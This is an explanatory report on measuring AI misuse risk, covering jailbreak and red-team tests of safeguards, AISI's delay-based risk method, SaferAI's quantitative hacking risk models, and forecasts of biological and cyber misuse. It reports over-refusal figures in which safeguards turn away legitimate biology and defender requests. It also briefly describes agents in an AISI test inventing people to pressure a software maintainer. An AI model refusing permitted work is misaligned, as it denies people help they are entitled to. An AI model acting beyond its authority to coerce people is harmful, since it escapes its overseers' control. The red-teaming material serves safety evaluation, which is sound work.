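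A model's refusal rate without its safeguards is a poor guide to how hard the finished product is to misuse. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the prompts in one set on high-risk biology. But OpenAI tested the model without the classifiers and other safeguards that surround it in the product, and used prompts designed to jailbreak models earlier than Astra. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested how well the safeguards as a whole stood up to combinations of popular techniques. It found no universal jailbreak and estimated that an attacker using its toolkit would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the same toolkit broke two other leading models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for under $300 each.

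Another way to measure safeguards is by how long experts need to get past them. UK AISI found a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart, although it has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. The time also depends on the type of harm. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow category of biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Developers have put most of their effort into a few dangers, which leaves models easier to misuse for other harms, such as fraud.

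In Davies's comparison, scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes some models' improved resistance to investment in safeguards rather than to greater capability. This is direct evidence that measuring capability and measuring the potential for misuse are separate tasks.

### Scoring the request and the answer

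A bank's training officer might ask a model for a sample scam email in German to teach staff what to look for, while a criminal gang might ask for the same email in order to send it. A tester who scores only the answer will treat the two cases alike. A tester who scores only the topic will likewise fail to distinguish an explanation of how ransomware works from working ransomware.

Scale's graders therefore give two scores. They first rate what the user asked for, from the prompt alone. Oathout and colleagues use this order because the same prompt looks innocent after a harmless answer and malicious after a dangerous one. The graders then read the answer and rate how much closer it brought the user to causing harm, judging by what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user who gets an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while one who gets working code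 only has to find a target.

The two scores together determine how serious a failure is. If a user asks for help checking their own code and the model supplies a working scanner for weaknesses, Scale calls it a medium finding. The same scanner is a critical finding if the user has named a target. Cover stories, such as claiming to be a professional tester, do not change the rating.

Scale also counts it as a failure when a model refuses a legitimate request. One reason is that most people who ask for security help are developers, students or defenders. A refusal hinders them, whereas an attacker can turn to a more permissive model. Another reason is that a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on any test that counted only refusals, so the refusal rate means little without a measure of how many harmless requests the model answered.

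In SecureBio's test of biology safeguards, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, down from 99%. Suppose people send 100,000 requests about biology and 100 of them are harmful. At these rates, Astra would stop about 17 more of the harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and turn away about 3,700 more of the harmless ones. The number of harmless requests turned away would probably be lower in practice, since test questions tend to be more borderline than everyday ones. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what the people who sent those 17 harmful requests would have done with the answers.

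In cybersecurity, it is easier to see how safeguards can hinder defenders. OpenAI has a set of tasks in which a defender needs a demonstration exploit to confirm that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, the version for vetted defenders. A red team that looked only for harmful answers would have counted the 2.4% as a success for the safeguards.

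### The AISI method: from jailbreaks to delay

Even after a well-designed test, a company has only a list of jailbreaks and a percentage, with no obvious way to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes a method for deciding, developed with several partners. The main idea is to measure how much the safeguards slow an attacker down, then estimate how many attackers would give up.

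Clymer and colleagues describe the method in detail for a hypothetical developer. Experts in the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask. Red-teamers try to get the answers from the protected model, in any order and with any wording. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as an unprotected model's answer. The result is a curve for each red-teamer that shows how many requests they had fulfilled after a given amount of time.

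The developer tests some safeguards, such as account bans, separately because they would disrupt the main test. Banned testers would spend less time looking for jailbreaks, so the developer instead tells them when they would have lost the account and adds a time penalty. To set the penalty, a separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. Experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team cannot try. The developer adds the penalties to the main results to get the total delay.

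An uplift model converts the delay into risk. For any situation, the expected yearly harm is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t on the attempt, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep going. Safeguards change p(t) by stretching it out. An attacker who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days for r requests with an unprotected model. With safeguards, the attacker needs r/Q + E(r) days to get equally far, where E(r) is the delay that the red team measured. The uplift is the harm with the protected model minus the harm with no model at all.

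In a simplified example with invented numbers, a hundred people a year attempt an attack, and anyone who finishes the work has a 10% chance of success. The work takes 90 days without AI and 30 with an unprotected model. The red team finds that the safeguards add 45 days.

| Situation | Days needed | People who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 90 | 3 | 0.3 |
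| Model without safeguards | 30 | 40 | 4.0 |
| Model with safeguards | 75 | 5 | 0.5 |

The model adds 0.2 successful attacks a year with safeguards and 3.7 without them. The developer can multiply the number of added attacks by the average damage per attack and compare the result with a limit it set in advance.

The estimate can quickly go out of date. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the 45 days shrink to almost nothing and the expected successes rise towards 4.0. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep working after release, and to be free to buy jailbreaks on the black market as an attacker might. The developer would have a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In their example simulation, the risk took three months to pass the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, because attackers still had weeks of work to do. The method suits slow projects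 like this, but it would not give a developer time to respond to an attack that takes two days.

The method's main advantage is that it helps interpret the red team's hours. A delay of five hours would hardly matter to someone planning a two-month project, but it could deter a bored teenager. The method's weakness is that most of its other inputs are expert guesses, especially how many people would try and how soon they would give up. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with very uncertain parameters and accept that some of its assumptions are false. They suggest choosing values that overstate the risk, but warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

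The method also covers only novices with less than $30,000. In a July 2026 paper on AI security policy, Eric Rescorla argues that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is not practical. If so, an honest red team would find that safeguards delay these users only briefly, and the developer would have to rely on something else. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers have begun to use safeguard tests to estimate the remaining risk, but this is still at an early stage.

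### When testers find nothing

If 300 jailbreak attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, even if the attempts were a random sample of what attackers might try. They never are, because a team tries only what it can think of. FAR.AI says its own clean results are "not a certificate of safety". It had held some attacks back, and for some models, expert knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

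The four private organisations that tested Astra found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI, which used Astra's chain of thought in its own searches, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and it added further protections in response. These results do not necessarily conflict, since OpenAI may have fixed those flaws before the outside firms could find them, or judged them less severe. But anyone who read only the outside firms' reports would have had too favourable a picture of the overall results.

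What testers find also depends on what they are told to look for. Feffer and colleagues showed this by rewriting real instructions from five organisations into 45 versions that named different harms in varying detail. They gave each version to the same attacker model and scored 20,812 of its attacks on five open-weight models. Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (about 1.31).

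Attacks on GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded model, succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions mentioned only physical harm in general, and 5.3% when they named a particular poison. A company that tells its testers to target the danger it has guarded against most carefully may therefore get a result that makes its model look safer than it is. The attackers in this experiment were models, and people might be less sensitive to wording. But scope matters even if they are, because a team told to look for bioweapons advice will not report on fraud. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) finds that current practice favours risks that are easy to measure, that regulators ask about or that have caused public controversy.

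People with freedom to explore can find ways to misuse a model that nobody had listed in advance. At least one documented case comes close to this. In 2025, testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combined ordinary software flaws in an OpenAI system with a weakness in the AI itself. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problems within one business day of hearing about them. A conventional security test might have missed the AI weakness, and a test of the model's refusals would probably have missed the software flaws.

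CAISI had found a new way to break into a system, though, not a new kind of harm. AISI's July incident was more surprising, because agents in a routine hacking test invented people to put pressure on a software maintainer. This was unauthorised action by a model rather than misuse, but it too came to light because the test allowed for unexpected results.

Companies could make such discoveries more likely by asking for them. Stelling and colleagues scored one company at only 10% on open-ended red-teaming by outsiders. In its framework, the company praised a "strong network" of expert testers but did not commit to any process for identifying new kinds of risk. A developer could set aside part of each exercise for testers who choose their own targets, though most of them would find nothing important and their results would be hard to compare across models.

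### Refusals and prevented harm

A refusal rate is the share of prompts a model refuses, and people can keep trying after a refusal. In RAND's hacking trial, refusals slowed participants down but did not stop them. The German-fraud gang could rephrase its request or download an open-weight model that doesn't refuse. The original refusal would then count as a success in the statistics, even though the pensioners still got the email.

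The AISI method counts the time attackers spend rephrasing, but it assumes that they keep using the same model. This is a cautious assumption for a developer estimating how much harm its own product might add. If many attackers switch to a weaker competitor, however, the method would overstate how much harm the safeguards prevent overall. FAR.AI's prices suggest that switching could save attackers a lot of money.

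A refusal rate can also understate what safeguards achieve. It gives every prompt equal weight, so a refusal that stops a competent person at the bottleneck of a serious attack counts the same as one that turns away a curious student. It also leaves out people who may never ask because they expect the company to report them.

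## Risk models: turning test scores into estimates of harm

Benchmark scores, trial results and refusal rates come in different units, and none of them measures harm directly. A company that wants to know whether a new model would add $1 million or $1 billion a year to global losses from hacking has to convert its test results into an estimate of harm. Quantitative risk models are meant to do this. Their builders break the harm into factors that people can estimate, work out how an AI model with a given score would change each factor, and combine the results.

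UK AISI's method for judging safeguards includes a risk model whose main input is the delay that a red team measures. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, starts from benchmark scores instead, in work published in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general method, and the companion paper by Murray and colleagues applies it to hacking.

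### The formula

The method multiplies four factors:

Expected yearly damage = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

Expected damage is an average over many imagined years, so any single year could turn out much better or worse.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A hundred criminals each attempt a certain fraud 10 times a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. That makes 1,000 attempts, 20 successes and $10 million in damage a year. Then a new AI model attracts another 50 criminals, gives each criminal time for 15 attempts a year, and raises the success rate to 3%.

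| Factor | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected yearly damage | $10 million | $33.75 million |

The damage more than triples, although no factor rises by more than half. Any one of the three changes alone would have brought the total to $15 million, and any two would have brought it to $22.5 million. Capability tests mainly help estimate the chance of success, so an analyst who considered only that factor would have predicted $5 million of extra damage instead of $23.75 million.

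An error in one factor changes the total by the same proportion. The damage is $67.5 million if the true success rate with the model is 6% rather than 3%, and $22.5 million if the model doesn't improve the success rate. Errors in the same direction multiply, so an analyst who guessed half the true value for each of the four factors would estimate a sixteenth of the true damage.

### The six steps

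SaferAI first selects scenarios, each combining an actor, a target and a method of attack. Actors range from OC1 to OC5 on a scale developed at RAND, where OC1 covers amateurs and OC5 the top operations of the most capable states. The categories allow 560 combinations for hacking alone. SaferAI dropped those that were unrealistic, nearly identical to others or unlikely to involve much help from AI, and favoured attacks that have been common. After several rounds of consultation with four cybersecurity experts, nine scenarios remained. They run from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a state that steals missile designs.

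One of the nine involves ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The attackers are gangs of about ten professionals, each with roughly $1 million to spend, and the targets are firms with 75 to 250 employees. The gangs also steal data and threaten to publish it.

The next step is to model each scenario. Murray and colleagues split the chance of success into stages, using the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, and include a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack. They then multiply the chances of success at each stage, given success at the stage before. They represent the whole scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link quantities and the probabilities for each quantity depend on the quantities that point to it. A benchmark score at one end of the diagram can therefore change the estimated damage at the other.

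Analysts must judge how finely to divide an attack. Experts find narrow questions easier to answer, but each extra division requires analysts to specify a route, and real attackers may take a different one. SaferAI kept the stages broad for state attackers, whose methods are often unknown.

The third step is to estimate the risk without AI. For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues arrived at 10 gangs, 200 attacks per gang per year, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per success:

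10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Each of these numbers comes from patchy evidence. The damage figure, for example, depends on how many victims pay. Two firms that track ransoms put the share at about 30%, while the security company Sophos put it at 56% in a survey. SaferAI used 30%, then checked whether the results made sense together. They imply that each gang member brings in about $210,000 a year before costs, which seemed plausible for skilled criminals.

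A cybersecurity expert reviewed every baseline. To test whether such reviews catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasoning behind those three. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and one set of estimates, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real mistakes.

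Fourth, SaferAI chooses indicators of what an AI model can do. Red-teaming and trials with people would be more informative, but they are expensive and their results apply only to the model tested, so SaferAI looked at more than 20 benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them. SaferAI tied each factor to one of the two benchmarks, and some of the pairings are a poor fit. For example, it concedes that neither benchmark suits ransom negotiations, but it used Cybench to estimate how they would go, reasoning that the benchmark's cryptography puzzles indicate how well an attacker could lock the files.

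The fifth step maps scores to factors. SaferAI asks experts to suppose that a particular benchmark task is the hardest one an AI model can solve, then estimate how likely the gang would be to complete this stage of the attack with that model's help. An expert might answer 30% for an easy task, 45% for a harder one and 70% for the hardest. Once the experts have done this for every factor, a company can use a new model's score to look up the estimated damage without consulting them again.

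SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for its Delphi study, and nine agreed to take part. The ransomware scenario has ten factors to estimate, each at five levels of difficulty, so every expert had to answer 50 questions. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. Between the two rounds, people with strong records in forecasting led an online discussion. According to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the process took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for one scenario.

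SaferAI did not have the resources to do that nine times. For the other scenarios, it had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer the questions in the roles of five security specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. Claude also made estimates for the ransomware scenario, so its estimates could be compared with people's.

The last step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each factor from the range an expert considered plausible, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. In each repetition, all the values come from the same expert. Someone who thinks AI helps criminals a great deal will probably give high estimates for every factor, and mixing those with a sceptic's estimates would make the total look more certain than it is.

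### What the nine scenarios showed

Murray and colleagues compared attackers without AI, attackers with the best AI of late 2025, and attackers with a hypothetical model that could solve every task on both benchmarks. They estimated that the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and that the hypothetical model would raise it further.

The largest increase from the AI of late 2025 was in the scenario with the amateur and the invoices, which is close to the German fraud. Claude's explanations cited personalised emails and quick research on victims. This estimate has some of the weakest evidence in the study, because neither benchmark tests persuasive writing. It depends on Claude's general impression of what AI can do and hardly at all on measured ability. It also seems at odds with Lukošiūtė and Swanda's finding that reported phishing did not rise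 notably in the year after ChatGPT appeared. Swanda is an author of both papers. Both findings could be right, since models improved a lot between 2023 and 2025.

In two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large firms, the expected damage fell. Claude's explanation was that the AI of the time would get in the way of skilled attackers or mislead them. That may be true, but Murray and colleagues found another cause in the way Claude expressed its uncertainty. For quantities such as the size of a ransom, the simulation uses distributions with this average:

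Average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline estimate for a ransom has a most likely value of $2 million, a range of $1 million to $9 million, and an average of $3 million. If Claude keeps the same most likely value but narrows the range to between $1 million and $3 million, the average falls to $2 million. Expected damage drops by a third, although nobody has said that ransoms will be smaller. Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, so part of the apparent fall in risk is an artefact of those ranges.

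None of the four factors was the main cause of the increases overall. In some scenarios AI mostly brought in more attackers, and in others it mostly improved their chances or increased the damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The explanation in Claude's output was that more frequent attacks raise the risk of being caught and may require infrastructure that attackers lack. AI also did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

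SaferAI paired small targets with large ones to see whether AI would let attackers take on bigger victims. It found no clear sign of this for ransomware. For attacks on electricity companies, the number of attackers targeting large companies grew relative to the number targeting small ones, mainly at the saturated level.

The estimates from human experts suggest that the bottlenecks in an attack change as AI improves. Without AI, a ransomware gang is more likely to fail at getting administrator rights than at spreading from one machine to others. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* reports that with the AI of late 2025, the gang is more likely to fail at spreading. A firm that expects its attackers to have AI might therefore put more effort into separating the parts of its network.

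### How wide the uncertainty is

The ransomware scenario gives an idea of how little the totals pin down. These are the yearly damages that Murray and colleagues obtained from Claude's estimates:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Saturates both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

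In the first row, the high figure is about 200 times the low one. The baseline of $102 million lies well inside both ranges and almost matches the most likely value for late 2025, though the comparison is rough because the baseline came from multiplying single best guesses. The most likely values alone would suggest that the AI of late 2025 had made almost no difference to this crime. SaferAI instead bases its claims of uplift on averages, which very high outcomes pull upwards.

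The range is so wide because every factor is uncertain. Claude's estimates for late 2025 ran from about 4 to 58 gangs, 71 to 588 attacks per gang, and a 0.4% to 15% chance of success. Even if we knew the true value of any one of these, the total would still be very uncertain.

Human experts predicted that AI would cause a far larger increase in damage than Claude predicted, in some comparisons over ten times as large. Claude's probability estimates were close to the human ones, within 6% on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound, so if two factors are each 70% lower, the total is 91% lower. Murray and colleagues accept that Claude's estimates of total risk may be systematically too low, and these are the only estimates they have for eight of the nine scenarios.

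The human estimates are not a reliable standard for comparison either. People disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of gangs has no such limit. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. A few very high possible values also raised the average increase so much that it lay above the middle half of the distribution.

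Some answers were odd. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same estimate whether the AI could solve an easy task or a hard one. Experts whose guesses are far from everyone else's should also be less sure of them. SaferAI scored how closely each expert followed this pattern, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly), and the scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8. Claude sometimes predicted less uplift from a more capable model, although it had been told that a model able to solve a task could also solve all easier ones.

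### Are the numbers worth having?

A figure like $103 million looks more exact than the evidence behind it. Murray and colleagues defend explicit numbers because they let experts see exactly where they disagree. If one expert thinks 10 gangs will use a model and another thinks 100, they can look for evidence about gangs, whereas they might not notice the disagreement if both just called the risk "significant". Numerical predictions can also be checked. Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly records show no change, its builders know the model needs fixing.

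These are good reasons to publish the estimates for each factor, but weaker reasons to publish a single total, which is the number people are most likely to quote without its range. The methodology paper describes 2025 work by Wisakanto and colleagues, who avoid some of this problem by using broad bands, each covering a different order of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. The range for ransomware is already so wide that using bands would lose little precision.

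Fabien, a commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, raised a more basic objection. He suspected that asking experts how much damage an AI model would do in a year would give better estimates than multiplying their answers to dozens of narrow questions. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and cited studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a question down improved the answers. It acknowledged that it did not know whether those findings apply here, or whether the improvement remains when the answers are combined.

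SaferAI also said that experts reach agreement more easily on narrow questions. Fabien thought this a bad argument, because experts who agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total must disagree with how the organisers combined the answers, and the method hides that disagreement. SaferAI answered that people who are asked for a total may each have a different scenario in mind. It would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use one to check the other, but has lacked the time and money. That check seems worth doing, because nobody yet knows whether the nine experts would agree with the total calculated from their answers. Asking only for the total, however, would not show defenders which stage of an attack to block.

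Fabien's other point, that attackers and defenders react to each other, is harder to answer. When a crime becomes more profitable, more criminals take it up, and when losses grow, victims spend more on security. In the invented example, victims might respond to the new model by improving their defences until the success rate falls back to 2%, which would cut the damage from $33.75 million to $22.5 million. SaferAI's models keep defences fixed and treat the factors as independent. SaferAI told Fabien that the models' static quality is probably their biggest drawback.

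The risk models also assume that attackers can use all of the AI's capabilities, with no refusals, classifiers or account bans. Murray and colleagues suggest that a later version could multiply by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, which red-teaming results would help estimate. If safeguards in the invented example kept 90% of the criminals from using the AI, and those criminals continued their attacks as they did without it, the added damage would fall from $23.75 million to about $2.4 million. The published estimates are therefore closer to the risk from an open-weight model than to the risk from a well-guarded product.

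The ranges also give little indication of how bad the worst year could be, because they reflect how unsure the experts are about the yearly average. A single attack that spread out of control might cost more than decades of ordinary ransomware, and people are poor at allowing for such events when they estimate an average. SaferAI recommends modelling such disasters separately. It also warns that its method can't account for kinds of attack nobody has thought of, and that adding up its nine narrow scenarios does not give the total risk from hacking.

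### The example of nuclear power

SaferAI compares its work to early risk modelling for nuclear reactors. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* recounts that regulators once argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. In 1966, experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators then needed probabilities to argue that severe accidents were possible but very unlikely.

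The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic estimates of the risk of reactor accidents in 1975, in a study known as WASH-1400. Critics attacked the study, and in 1979 the commission rejected some of its findings. But the study had found that much of the risk came from seemingly minor events rather than the spectacular failures regulators had concentrated on, and the Three Mile Island accident developed that way later that year. The commission later set numerical limits, including less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration similarly requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

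SaferAI hopes AI risk modeling will follow the same course, with critics improving a flawed first attempt over decades. The history shows that a risk model can be useful while its totals are still in dispute, since WASH-1400 was most valuable for showing where the danger came from.

The comparison with nuclear risk models is weaker for the numerical estimates. A reactor valve fails at much the same rate from year to year, whereas hackers look for the least protected part of a system and change their methods when defenders catch on. Hackers also rarely publish their failures, and the AI they use may be replaced within months. Fabien argued too that nuclear estimates rely much more on modelling, while SaferAI mostly multiplies expert guesses. AI risk models may therefore need constant revision and never become as stable as the nuclear ones.

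SaferAI has also not yet compared its risk models with records of actual attacks, though some of the data exist. Anthropic, for example, has analysed the techniques in 832 cases of malicious use. The comparison will be difficult because AI and crime are both changing, which makes it hard to tell which AI model caused which rise in attacks. But outsiders could check at least one of SaferAI's predictions. Murray and colleagues expect that once AI models saturate BountyBench, each gang in one of their ransomware scenarios will carry out many more attacks, enough for security firms to notice.

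### When the benchmarks fall behind

The experts estimated harm from a simplified version of the test results, which weakened the link between scores and harm from the start. To place the best AI of late 2025 on the BountyBench scale, Murray and colleagues used results for OpenAI's o3, which had solved five tasks. In their ranking of 47 tasks from easiest to hardest, these were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. The mapping requires a single level of ability, so they used a formula that treated o3 as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks.

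The scores are also out of date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved about 20% of Cybench, and by October Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 55%. Even then, SaferAI had no BountyBench results from newer models, and thought it was probably underestimating the uplift. Astra has since broken into a widely used browser with almost no human direction. The best models of December 2026 are therefore probably much closer to SaferAI's saturated level than to its late-2025 level, and some may be well past the saturated level. The mapping stops at the hardest task, so it gives the same estimate for a model that can barely solve that task and one that solves it easily.

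SaferAI is working on adding other evidence, including tests on simulated networks and records of incidents. Trials with people could also supply some of the numbers directly. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a simpler model, based on past cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events. One of its questions is how much more likely a lone attacker would be to cause an epidemic if AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. A large enough trial, using a harmless stand-in for the virus, could estimate a change like that without anyone having to guess laboratory ability from a benchmark score. The number of people who would attempt such an attack would still be a guess.

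If the estimates become good enough, regulators could set limits on expected harm instead of capability. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, also uses Bayesian networks for this purpose. For now, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, but they consider the results useful for comparisons, such as which risks to deal with first. Even these comparisons need care, because Claude's narrow ranges exaggerated the apparent fall in risk in two scenarios.

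The risk models are more dependable as a guide to what to measure next. SaferAI's work has shown that security researchers lack a good benchmark of how well AI models can deceive people, and that estimates of damage depend heavily on how many criminals would adopt a new tool, which no benchmark measures. Repeating the expert study for one scenario would cost about half a percent of what Active Site spent on its laboratory trial.

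## Forecasts of misuse and how to check them

SaferAI asked experts for numbers to use in a calculation. Other researchers ask people directly what will happen and by when. Good forecasts would be valuable because some precautions take years to prepare, but there is very little evidence on how well anyone can forecast misuse.

### Capability, use and harm

A prediction that criminals will do great damage with AI combines three forecasts: that a capability will arrive, that people will misuse it, and that serious harm will follow. Suppose that in 2021 someone gave a 90% chance that by 2025 a free model would write faultless German. If it did, they saw a 50% chance that fraud gangs would widely adopt it, and if the gangs did, a 10% chance that pensioners' losses would double. The chance of all three is

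0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045, or 4.5%

The model's arrival confirms the forecast about its capability but raises the chance of doubled losses only from 4.5% to 5%, because nearly all the uncertainty was about the gangs and their victims.

The three forecasts also draw on different evidence. Capability forecasters can extend trends in benchmark scores and soon check their forecasts against public results. Misuse and harm depend on motives, defences and luck, which benchmarks don't measure. For example, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) forecasts how more conflict outside the great powers would affect catastrophic terrorism. It concludes that attacks would probably succeed more often, but expresses less confidence that there would be more attempts or that each successful attack would do more damage.

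### Capability forecasts have run low

Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was higher than most predictions, but models reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. According to Todd, it seems to have solved one in September 2026.

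AI experts underestimated the pace of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, underestimated it the most, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. But Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he thinks they were right. People can therefore badly underestimate what models can do without underestimating their effects on the world so far.

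Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* is slightly more relevant to misuse. It scores 421 people's predictions for 2025. They expected the best model to score 62% on the hacking benchmark Cybench, and it scored 82%. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI thinks forecasters missed this mainly because they underestimated how much models could help non-experts.

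One such result does not prove the forecasters wrong, since events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 30% for something that happens scores 0.49, worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%. Only an average over many questions shows whether a forecaster is good. OpenAI's rating is also a judgement about a capability, so it could rise without anyone attempting an attack.

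### What experts expected of biological risk

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert estimated a 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. This estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

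Most of the experts did not expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030. When the researchers had the test run, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched them by April 2025. The experts also thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. If developers kept capable models proprietary and protected them against jailbreaks, and if companies that make synthetic DNA had to screen their orders, the median estimate of the risk fell to 0.4%.

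The experts estimated a yearly risk of 1.5% while imagining a world in which models had the ability, which most of them expected to be years away. They may have assumed other advances would come with it, so we can't combine these results to conclude that the yearly risk is now 1.5%. An expert who learned that a model had passed so early could reasonably conclude that the danger had come sooner, or that the test was a weaker sign of danger than it had seemed.

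A later survey by the same institute suggests that many would lean towards the latter. Some months after o3 matched the virologists, the median respondent still gave a 0.3% chance of a similar outbreak in 2028. This is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.3%, which was the median among experts alone. The later panel also included superforecasters, who tend to give lower estimates.

### The nearest thing to a scored misuse forecast

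Nobody appears to have published a scorecard like Todd's for forecasts of misuse. The later survey comes closest, because its respondents predicted the result of Active Site's laboratory trial before anyone outside the project knew it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the predictions of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists with the actual result.

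| | Novices who complete the core tasks with only the internet | With models as well |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

People expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant effect. Forecasters who had underestimated models on benchmarks would have had reason to raise their expectations for this trial. Even a forecaster who correctly predicted how fast benchmark scores would rise could easily have been wrong about how much the models would help a novice in a laboratory.

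Superforecasters gave lower figures than the experts both in this survey, where they did best, and in Todd's comparison, where they were among the worst. Low figures were wrong for benchmarks but closer to right for the trial, so the two results do not show whether superforecasters understood the laboratory better or just tend to expect less change. With groups this small, their lead over the experts in this survey could also be due to chance. The virologists may have done poorly because people who have done a procedure for years can forget how hard it was to learn.

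After hearing the results, 65 of the 77 answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a small change given how wrong most had been about the trial. They evidently thought the number of novices who can do the laboratory work is only one part of the risk. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a new trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, a fivefold difference, their median estimate of outbreak risk only about doubled, to 0.7%.

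The trial measured a step on the way to misuse, and the outbreak question covered more than misuse, because "human-caused" included accidental leaks from laboratories. A respondent who worried mainly about accidents could give the same 0.3% as one who worried mainly about terrorists, although AI might affect the two dangers very differently.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

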